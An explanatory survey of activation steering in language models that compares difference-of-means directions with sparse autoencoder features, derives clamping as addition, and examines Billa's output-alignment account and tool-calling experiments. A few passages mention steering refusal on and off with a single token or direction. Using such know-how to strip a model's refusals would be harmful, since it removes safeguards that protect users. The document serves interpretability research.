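# Why some concepts can be steered with dense directions and others may need sparse features

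## Concepts as directions, and how models are steered with them

Activation steering controls a large language model by changing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Usually, a researcher picks a concept, such as sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge, finds a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and adds a multiple of that list to the model's internal state as it generates text. If this works, the output expresses the concept more strongly and is still a sensible reply. The method works very well for some concepts, but for others it has almost no effect or ruins the text before the concept appears, and researchers disagree about why.

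There are two common ways to find the list of numbers. One is to take averages over labelled examples. The other is to look the concept up in a large dictionary learned by a second, smaller network. One proposed explanation for the uneven results is that some concepts can be steered only with the dictionary method.

### What a model computes for each token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities through a series of layers, which are blocks of computation that run one after another. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. This list is called the activation, and it can be treated as a vector, meaning a point or an arrow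 in a space with one dimension per number.

Each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, computes an update, and adds it back to the vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the residual stream as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. A vector that a researcher adds halfway up therefore reaches every later layer, unless those layers cancel it. Information also passes between tokens, but only from earlier ones to later ones. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the more probable the token.

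Steering interrupts this process at some chosen layer and replaces the activation *h* by

*h* + *αv*

where *v* is the steering vector and *α*, the steering strength, sets how much of it goes in. The term steerability, as used here, means how reliably this changes the output in the intended way. Studies measure it very differently, which will matter later.

### The linear representation hypothesis

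The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has an intelligible effect. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation further along that direction carries more of the concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises this by writing an activation as a sum of concept vectors, *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, relate the idea to older work on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If concepts add up in this way, adding another concept vector should make the model continue as though that concept were already present.

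It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong form include models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is hard to refute, but it doesn't imply that any particular untested concept is a direction. Even the word vectors were inconsistent, with one well-known set reaching 75% accuracy on analogy tests but less than 30% on a larger benchmark.

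Even if a simple linear classifier can detect a concept in the activations, adding a vector will not necessarily change the output. The best-known theory connecting detection and steering applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but steering for sentiment, for example, has worked best in the middle layers. Bigelow and colleagues say it is unclear precisely why steering methods work.

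### Finding a direction by averaging

The simplest way to find a direction starts from two piles of text, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. Run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer, average within each pile, and subtract:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ⁺) − (1/*M*) Σ *h*(*y*ⱼ⁻)

Here *y*ᵢ⁺ is the *i*-th of *N* texts with the concept, *y*ⱼ⁻ is the *j*-th of *M* texts without it, and *h*(*y*) is the activation the model computes for text *y*. This is the difference of means. Whatever the two sets of texts have in common contributes about equally to both averages, so the subtraction roughly cancels it and leaves what differs between them, which is ideally mostly the concept.

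The piles can be small. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 50 texts in each, and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods of controlling models, used 72.

Anthropic researchers worked on a larger scale when they looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for each emotion. Subtracting the mean across emotions gave a vector for each one, so sadness, for example, was in effect compared with other emotions. They also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally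 neutral text, because these had sometimes contaminated the results.

A vector of this kind is a dense direction, meaning that it is computed directly from activations, without a learned dictionary. The difference of means is the main example, but one can also train a linear classifier (a probe) to tell the two sets apart and steer with its weights.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of *d* dimensions can have at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. A language model plausibly deals with far more than *d* concepts, and with more than *d* directions, some must overlap even when the concepts are unrelated. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts, each a change of sign along its own axis. The three axes are at right angles to one another in three dimensions, but they cannot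 all be in a plane.

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. The overlap can be small because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other in a space of thousands of dimensions. But because of the overlap, pushing along one concept's direction also pushes slightly along others.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover the separate directions from the mixture. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen write its two halves in a form equivalent to this:

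encoder: *z* = σ(*h* W_enc + b_enc)

decoder: *ĥ* = *z* W_dec + b_dec

The input *h* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers. The encoder's output *z* is a list of *m* numbers, with *m* much larger than *d*, and each number is the activation value of one feature. W_enc is a table of learned weights with *d* rows and *m* columns, and b_enc is a list of *m* learned offsets. The function σ removes weak responses. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, σ keeps a feature's number unchanged if that number reaches the feature's own learned threshold, and sets it to zero otherwise. In the decoder, W_dec has *m* rows and *d* columns, b_dec is a list of *d* learned offsets, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation.

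Each row of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. If only features 12 and 4,051 are active for some token, with values 3 and 1, the rebuilt activation is b_dec plus three times row 12 plus row 4,051. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, but training finds the vectors without anyone specifying which concepts to look for.

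Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the number of non-zero entries in *z*, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much this number counts. The network is therefore trained to rebuild each activation accurately while using few features at a time.

People or other language models name the features after this procedure, for instance by reading the texts on which a feature is active, and they can get the names wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete, so a concept that a researcher cares about may have no feature of its own. If there is a suitable feature, researchers can steer by adding its decoder direction to the activations, as with a difference of means, or by clamping the feature, which means fixing its activation value regardless of the input.

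### What "sparse" does and does not describe

The word "sparse" in "sparse features" means that only a few of the dictionary's entries are active on any one token. It does not mean that a feature's decoder direction is mostly zeros. The penalty in the training formula applies to *z*, the list of feature activations, and not to the rows of W_dec, so nothing pushes the coordinates of a decoder direction towards zero. Like a difference of means, a decoder direction generally has non-zero numbers throughout.

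Counting the zeros in a steering vector does not show whether it came from averaging or from an SAE. In their main steering comparison, Wu and colleagues scaled both kinds of vector to length one and added both to the activations by the same formula. "Dense" and "sparse" therefore describe how researchers found a direction. If one kind steers a concept better in such a comparison, the reason must be the vector's direction or the strength at which the experimenters applied it.

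### How unevenly steering succeeds

The same emotion vector can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the question the model is asked. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how an unspecified man felt and steered its reply, which began "He feels", at half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Steering with an emotion's vector reliably made the matching emotion word more probable and the others less probable, and the text that followed clearly expressed the emotion. The angry vector, for example, produced descriptions of clenched fists and bared teeth. When they asked the model about its own feelings, the matching word again became more probable, but so did related ones, and the continuations expressed the emotion more faintly. With the same angry vector, the model wrote that it was functioning properly and was unsure whether it had feelings.

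The most famous success in steering with an SAE feature came in 2024, when a team at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising the feature's activation turned the model's output towards the bridge. This result is not typical. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in two of Google's Gemma models. Another language model gave each output a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, and steering with differences of means averaged 0.239.

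The results are most confusing for punctuation and formatting habits. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used differences of means to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often worked less well than asking for them in the prompt. Fan and colleagues tried 150 concepts on three small models and counted an attempt as a success if the reply was coherent, answered the prompt and showed the concept. With differences of means, steering succeeded in 9 to 12% of attempts, depending on the model, for their low-level group, which includes "many exclamation marks" and "no punctuation", and in roughly 20 to 30% for concepts of tone, persona or topic.

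Those figures are for whole groups, and the low-level group includes demands such as exactly three bullet points, which Fan and colleagues thought might be impossible to steer. The percentages also pool every strength tried, including those too weak to show the concept and those strong enough to ruin the reply. Bas and Novak also looked at the best point on the curve, where style and format cues were among the highest-scoring categories. The two studies used different models and different lists of behaviours, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but reading only one would make the matter seem more settled than it is.

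Some of the variation appears to be real rather than an artifact of scoring. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the concept "continent" shifted the relevant probability by 0.77, while steering for parity concepts (whether a number is odd or even) typically shifted it by less than 0.01.

### Concept, method or test

Steering a concept can fail for three reasons. The model may not represent the concept as a direction, or may represent it in a way that has little effect on the output. The method may produce a poor direction, because the averaged vector mixes the concept with other things or because the dictionary has no feature that matches it well. Or the direction may be fine, but the experimenters tried it at the wrong layer, at the wrong strength or on an unhelpful prompt.

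In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful single direction often exists, and that the difficulty is the amount of searching needed to find it. Many studies use the same one or few layers for all concepts (Bas and Novak used layer 15 throughout), but Robertson and colleagues found that different concepts steer best at different depths. Some can be steered over a wide range of layers and strengths, while others can be steered only within a narrow range that a fixed setting will usually miss.

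This seems right as a warning about fixed settings, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Robertson and colleagues searched all layers and nine strengths, and their best results were still worse for concepts whose direction shifts between contexts (correlation of −0.46). Bas and Novak also cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who tried all layers and strengths and still found many behaviours they could not steer and some that moved the wrong way.

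These explanations predict different results. If the problem is the concept, a difference of means and an SAE feature should tend to fail on the same concepts. If the problem is averaging, the SAE feature should succeed on some concepts where the difference of means fails, which is the hypothesis that some concepts need sparse features. If the problem is the test, a wider search should turn many of either method's failures into successes. A comparison at one layer can't separate these explanations cleanly, since a method may lose there only because its best layer is elsewhere. Studies that use the same label may also be testing different concepts. Lee and colleagues note that "gender" has meant turning "king" into "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another.

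## What each intervention does to the activations

Adding a difference of means and clamping an SAE feature both add a fixed direction to the activation. Clamping does so by passing the activation through the SAE, changing one feature's value and rebuilding the result. A few lines of algebra show that only the amount added depends on the input. This matters for comparing the two methods, because studies often change the direction, the amount and the set of steered tokens at once.

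### Clamping as a form of addition

Difference-of-means steering adds the same vector to the activation at every steered token, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, however strongly that activation already expresses the concept.

Clamping takes four steps. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the procedure that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for the Golden Gate Bridge:

1. Encode *h* into feature activations *z*, decode these into the rebuilt activation *ĥ*, and keep the error *e* = *h* − *ĥ*.
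2. Replace the value *z*_f of the chosen feature *f* by a constant *c*.
3. Decode the edited list.
4. Add *e* back.

The last step is there because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. The SAEs trained by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a model running only on the reconstructions could lose up to 35% of it.

Since the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of decoder directions, changing the value of feature *f* from *z*_f to *c* adds (*c* − *z*_f)*d*_f to it, where *d*_f is that feature's decoder direction, and leaves the rest alone. Steps 3 and 4 therefore give

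*h*′ = *ĥ* + (*c* − *z*_f)*d*_f + *e*

and since *ĥ* + *e* = *h*,

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *z*_f(*h*))*d*_f

The other features, the decoder's offset and the error all cancel. The encoder affects the result only through *z*_f(*h*), which determines how far the activation moves. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the same form for ablation, which aims to remove a feature. Setting the feature to a reference value *r* adds (*r* − *z*_f)*d*_f, and switching it off adds −*z*_f*d*_f.

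### A worked example

Take an activation with three numbers, *h* = (1, 2, 0), and a feature with decoder direction *d*_f = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Suppose the feature's value is 0.5 on this token and the experimenter clamps it to 5. The amount to add is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so

*h*′ = (1, 2, 0) + 4.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, 4.7, 3.6)

On a second token, with *h* = (1, 2.5, 4), the feature already has the value 4, so clamping adds only 1 × *d*_f. The table compares this with adding a constant amount of the same direction, and with adding the mean difference *v* = (0.5, 2, 3) at strength 1.

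| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before steering | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2.5, 4) |
| Feature value *z*_f | 0.5 | 4 |
| Clamp the feature to 5 | (1, 4.7, 3.6) | (1, 3.1, 4.8) |
| Add 4.5 × *d*_f | (1, 4.7, 3.6) | (1, 5.2, 7.6) |
| Add the mean difference *v* | (1.5, 4, 3) | (1.5, 4.5, 7) |

The mean difference also changes the first coordinate, which the decoder direction doesn't change. That coordinate could represent part of the concept, or something else that happened to differ between the two sets of texts.

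If the second token's feature value had been 7, clamping to 5 would have added −2 × *d*_f and weakened the concept. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses plain addition to avoid such sign changes.

If the feature is inactive, *z*_f is zero and clamping adds exactly *c* × *d*_f, the same as plain addition. Features are usually inactive. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had between 1 million and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The two rules are also similar at high strengths. If *c* is ten times the largest value the feature normally takes, subtracting *z*_f changes the amount added by at most a tenth. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp features to values outside their observed range, so in practice the two rules should often have nearly the same effect.

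### Direction, amount and tokens

Any steering experiment of this kind involves a direction, a rule for how far to move activations along it, and a choice of which tokens to change. Using a difference of means instead of an SAE feature's decoder direction changes only the direction. With either one, you can clamp activations along the direction or add a constant multiple of it, on every token or just one.

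The amount added depends on both *α* and the length of *v*, so comparing *α* alone can mislead. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), several difference-of-means vectors between refusing and complying ranged in length from 2.8 to 5.9 in one 8-billion-parameter model. When the experimenters scaled all of them to length one, the *α* needed to flip the model's response to a typical prompt varied little between vectors. Without that scaling, the longer vectors would have needed a smaller *α* and looked more efficient simply because they were longer.

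Other studies measure steering strength in other units, so a strength of 1 would mean something different in each. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the push to a fraction of each token's activation length, since these lengths differ between layers and models. Wu and colleagues used multiples of a feature's maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to absolute values from 100 to 575 and picked the best value for each feature.

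### Changing only the amount

The most direct test of the rule is in an appendix to AxBench. Wu and colleagues added decoder directions in their main comparison. In the appendix, they clamped the same SAE features at 14 target values, from 0.4 to 100 times the feature's maximum, and used the same combined score from 0 to 2.

| Rule | Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 31 | Average |
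|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Clamping upwards only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Clamping lowered the average score by 0.077, roughly halving it. In the main results, differences of means outscored SAE features by 0.074, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of direction. The sign changes described above do not seem to be the cause, because clamping only upwards, which leaves a feature unchanged if it already exceeds the target, did no better overall.

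This result is hard to reconcile with the algebra, which implies that the two rules should have almost the same effect if most features are inactive on most tokens, especially at the higher strengths. Oddly, Wu and colleagues also found that weak clamping affected the output much as strong clamping did, making it include more of the concept and follow the instruction less closely. One possible cause is that the experiment followed their printed formulas for clamping, which omit σ, the function that sets weak responses to zero. In that case, *z*_f would rarely be zero, and clamping would have added an erratic amount even on tokens where the feature was off. Until someone settles this, the ablation is better evidence that implementation matters than that clamping is inferior.

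An experiment with a dense direction points the other way. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered them back. Their directions came from a linear classifier and pointed almost the same way as the difference of means. They compared three rules:

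- add the same vector to every token;
- move each token to a target position along the direction, which is clamping without an SAE;
- reflect each token across the classifier's boundary, so that tokens further on the wrong side move further.

On Llama-3.3-70B, all three rules restored much of the lost behaviour, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of about 71 to 78. But constant addition lowered performance on all three capability benchmarks and produced the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved capability best. Moving tokens to a target preserved it nearly as well, except for honesty on Llama, where the activations of neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the rule moved them too.

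Neither adaptive rule changes a token that is already on the right side of the boundary, so this experiment varies which tokens are steered as well as by how much. Herbster and colleagues also used much milder targets than AxBench. They set theirs relative to the average position of examples with the desired trait, whereas AxBench went up to 100 times a feature's maximum activation.

There is also a more general reason why clamping and addition can differ even when the average push is the same. Let *s*(*h*) be the model's sensitivity, meaning how much some output changes per small step along *d*_f. Averaged over prompts, and for small pushes, clamping has the effect

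mean of (*c* − *z*_f)*s* = (*c* − mean *z*_f) × (mean *s*) − cov(*z*_f, *s*)

The last term is the covariance between the feature's value and the sensitivity. Guo and colleagues derive a similar term for edits that vary between prompts, and it is zero for a fixed addition. If the model responds most to the direction in contexts where the feature is already active, clamping makes its largest changes in the contexts where the model responds least.

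### Changing only the tokens

Many experimenters steer every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, kept the difference-of-means direction but varied how many tokens they applied it to, starting from the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, including safety, sentiment and politeness, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control, with a smaller loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. In one example, they steered only the last prompt token towards refusal, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering.

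Steering throughout generation still gave stronger control in some settings. Zhu and Zhu do not know whether the effect of brief steering lasts because it changes a persistent internal state or because the first steered words become context for the rest. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on AxBench with trained rather than averaged vectors, where steering a few prompt tokens worked better than steering the whole sequence.

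The best steering strength also depends on how many tokens are steered. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers a random share of tokens, text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share grew, and the best strength tended to be higher when the share was smaller. Two studies that report the same *α* may therefore apply quite different total amounts of steering.

Papers use "clamping" for different interventions. Templeton and colleagues hold the feature at a fixed value whatever the input. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes a feature only where it is already active. That makes sense for removing knowledge, but it could hardly introduce the Golden Gate Bridge into a conversation about something else.

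### Why the effect rises and then falls

With either kind of direction, a push that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large ruins the text. Wu and colleagues found that replies followed the instruction less well as strength increased, for every steering method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers but mostly kept rising at the later layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For all seven, the match with the target improved with strength, but fluency and formatting got worse at high strengths. Templeton and colleagues got nonsense when they clamped features to around 100 times their maximum activation.

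Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of this for differences of means. They study a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, and they treat each concept as a separate set of tokens. For a token *t*, let *M*(*t*) be its average log-probability after texts with the concept minus its average log-probability after texts without it. Steering then changes the token's probability from *p*(*t*) to

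*p*_α(*t*) = *p*(*t*) e^(*αM*(*t*)) / *S*

where *S* is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are only three tokens, "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and *M* values of 0, 2 and 3. At *α* = 2 the probabilities are about 9%, 50% and 41%. At *α* = 4 "the" is near 0%, "happy" is at 14% and "ecstatic" is at 86%. A token's probability increases only while its *M* is above the current average, and that average rises as probability moves to the tokens with the highest *M*. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then decline, and those outside the target concept peak first. At intermediate values of *α*, concept words are common and several of them are still likely.

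The cost grows differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is how badly the model predicts real text. For small strengths the increase is approximately

½*Vα*²

where *V* is the variance of *M* over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to *α* because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum. Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the damage, while the concept's probability only about doubles its gain. This is why a modest push can be a good bargain and a large one is not.

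In the three-token example, though, the combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" never falls. For the concept as a whole, the theory predicts an S-shaped curve that levels off at high strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on 11 models and 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and used another model to judge whether the replies contained the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Where they dipped, the most probable next token at some strengths was a punctuation mark, such as a dash, and the output degenerated.

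A second result, for full-sized models, helps explain how this can happen. Later layers rescale the activation to a standard length before they use it. If *αv* is large enough, *h* contributes almost nothing after rescaling, and the next-token probabilities depend only on *v*, not on the prompt. The model then repeats the tokens that the output layer matches best with *v*, which need not be sensible words for the concept. The argument requires only a non-zero vector at every position, so it also applies to a decoder direction and to clamping at a very high value.

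Some of the fall also comes from the scoring. AxBench's combined score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of its three parts is zero, so a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question scores zero.

Not every behaviour follows this pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an AI agent. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until a sudden collapse. For eagerness to use tools, the results got worse at intermediate strengths before settling into a new kind of output. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the agent's habit of asking the user, and no strength produced the intended alternative. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction as well as the size of the change to the activations, partly because the autonomy vector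 was usable at a strength of 3 while the deference vector caused a collapse at the same strength. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain that difference.

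## The view that a concept must line up with the model's output

At very high strengths, the next word depends only on which tokens the output layer matches best with the steering vector. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa argues that this match also determines whether steering works at ordinary strengths. On this view, a difference of means can steer a concept only if the output layer matches it with the concept's words. This is the only one of the main explanations for uneven steering that gives an explicit rule for which method suits which concept. SAE features should help where the model represents a concept in a form that the output layer cannot yet decode.

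### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

A model scores every token by rescaling its final activation and then comparing it with that token's output vector:

scores = W_U · norm(*h*_L)

Here *h*_L is the activation after the last layer, and W_U is the table of output vectors. Because all layers share the residual stream, one can apply the same two steps to the activation *h*_ℓ at any earlier layer ℓ. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

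Billa turns the lens into a measure of accuracy. It needs a family of prompts that each have one correct next token, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", which should continue with "Thursday". Then

A_lin(ℓ) = the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score at layer ℓ

Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would score practically zero.

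A low A_lin does not show that the model lacks the information, because the activation may hold it in a form that the output layer can't read. To check for this, Billa trains a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network that corrects the activation before the output layer reads it. A_mlp is the accuracy with this correction, and the probe gap is the difference:

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

The gap can be large. For sequences such as the days of the week, A_mlp was already 0.91 at layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers, while A_lin stayed at zero until layer 18 and peaked at 0.71. For geography prompts, the probe reached perfect accuracy, but the logit lens never exceeded 0.28.

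### Three regimes and the reasoning behind them

Billa uses the two accuracies to sort concepts, and layers, into three regimes:

| A_mlp | A_lin | Interpretation | Method expected to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not represent the concept here | None |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not output-aligned | Perhaps SAE features, but not a difference of means |
| High | High | The concept is output-aligned | Difference of means |

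The argument for the table is short. Write *C* for the two steps that turn an activation into scores. Billa treats *C* as roughly linear, so that adding a steering vector *v* gives

*C*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*v*)

The effect of steering is then *C*(*v*), the scores the output layer would give the steering vector by itself. Steering makes the words with the highest scores more likely, whether or not the target word is among them.

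### The evidence for output alignment

Billa first compared concepts across five broad families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies) and found a rank correlation of 0.18 between peak A_lin and steerability, which was not significant. These families differ in number of possible answers, prompt format and number of examples. Billa suspected that these differences were hiding the pattern, and built 25 matched families to remove them. Each matched family has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, with about 22 items per answer and the same prompt template set-up.

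For each family and layer, Billa computed the difference of means between prompts with the target answer and prompts with the other answer, then added it to the second group. The steering effect was the largest resulting rise in the target's probability at any layer. Across 24 of the matched families, the rank correlation between peak A_lin and this effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Peak A_lin in one model also predicted steering in another. For example, Gemma's values had a correlation of 0.88 with the steering effects in Llama-8B.

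The table shows some of the families on Gemma-2-2B. The third column is the position of the target word when *C*(*v*) ranks the whole vocabulary.

| Family | Peak A_lin | Rank of target word | Length of *v* | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| Metal / wood | 0.375 | 1 | 132.8 | 0.167 |
| Mammal / bird | 0.415 | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
| Singular / plural | 0.142 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
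| Even / odd | 0.265 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| Natural / artificial | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

The choice of layer also mattered. Billa tried to redirect prompts about London to Paris. Steering Gemma at its middle layer, where A_lin was zero, left the text unchanged, but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Within each of the five broad families, the rank correlation across layers between A_lin and the steering effect was 0.72 to 0.87. This is partly because both rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth.

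A classifier that detects the concept apparently can't replace the lens. Billa trained linear probes at every layer of Gemma, and all were over 93% accurate, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. But the accuracy figures may overstate how well the probes detect the concept. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the target answer, so if the task was to pick these out, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time.

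Other work supports the distinction without this problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from one built to separate two classes to the difference of means. They tested every direction at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detection direction was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question (*r* = −0.002).

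So Billa seems to be right that being able to detect a concept is not enough to steer it, but this doesn't by itself show that the missing condition was output alignment.

### Weak points in the correlations

Some of the overall correlation comes from families with A_lin near zero, which hardly respond to steering. A cluster of these will produce a high correlation even if A_lin predicts little about the rest. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models, but each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 families.

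It is also odd that A_lin predicts the steering effect better than *C*(*v*) does. If the equation above describes how steering works, the score that *C*(*v*) gives to the target word should be the best predictor, because that score is the effect the equation describes. On three models, its correlation with the steering effect was 0.73 to 0.84, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for A_lin. Billa's explanation is that A_lin reflects how the whole concept is organised in the output space. A_lin may also partly measure whether the model was going to give the right one-word answer anyway. In the five broad families, A_lin was never above 0.17 on the prompts that Gemma got wrong.

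Vector length may also explain part of the difference. Billa's main experiments used each difference of means at its natural length, and Billa reports no search over strengths. The even/odd vector was about an eighth as long as the Europe/Asia vector, so adding it changed the model's activations much less. Length can't be the whole explanation, because "odd" ranked 15,198th for the even/odd vector, and lengthening that vector would mostly promote other words. But for concepts with a short vector that points the right way, such as singular and plural, a higher strength might have produced a larger effect.

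For choosing a layer, A_lin is hardly better than the much simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer. That rule gave the same effect in three of the five broad families and a somewhat smaller effect in the other two (0.120 instead of 0.130 for arithmetic, 0.066 instead of 0.084 for geography). Both rules worked much better than steering at the middle layer. This may be because the task is to raise the probability of one token, which steering near the output can do directly.

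Billa's sentiment family tests whether steering makes the model answer with the word "positive" or "negative", and on Gemma the probability rose by only 0.019. But someone who steers for sentiment usually wants the model to write in a more positive tone, which needn't involve either word. Steering for tone has worked best in the middle layers.

### Steering before the concept lines up

The most direct test of output alignment is of how models choose tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a weather service. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over a few requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from a second tool's. Adding this difference at the last token of a new request often made the model call the second tool.

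They then removed from each vector its components along the output directions of the listed tools' names. If steering works because the vector lines up with the output direction of the right name, it should fail after this change. The table gives the percentage of calls that switched, across 30 pairs of tools.

| Model | Depth | Full vector | Output-aligned part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 97 | 97 |
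| | 82% | 100 | 73 |
| | Last layer | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 93 | 93 |
| | 89% | 93 | 60 |
| | Last layer | 93 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 87 | 87 |
| | 77% | 93 | 73 |
| | Last layer | 97 | 0 |

At the last layer, the output-aligned part produces the entire steering effect, as Billa's equation implies. In the middle layers, removing that part doesn't change the effect. In the converse experiment, at layer 23 of Qwen 3 4B, the difference of means switched 46% of calls, while a vector of the same length built only from the tool names' output vectors switched none. At the last layer, the vector built from output vectors switched 78% of calls and the difference of means switched 67%.

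This is strong evidence against the equation as a general account of steering. The task was much like Billa's, in which success depends on the first token of a name. It is weaker evidence against A_lin as a predictor, because A_lin describes the model's own activations, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues removed part of the steering vector. They also found that steering had no effect in the earliest layers they tried, which fits Billa's results.

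Refusal, which has no single correct word, raises the same difficulty. Billa steered refusal successfully in a small Llama model, but replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This measures detection, which Billa treats elsewhere in the study as a poor guide to steering. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies A_lin itself to refusal by using a fixed list of refusal and compliance tokens in place of the one correct answer.

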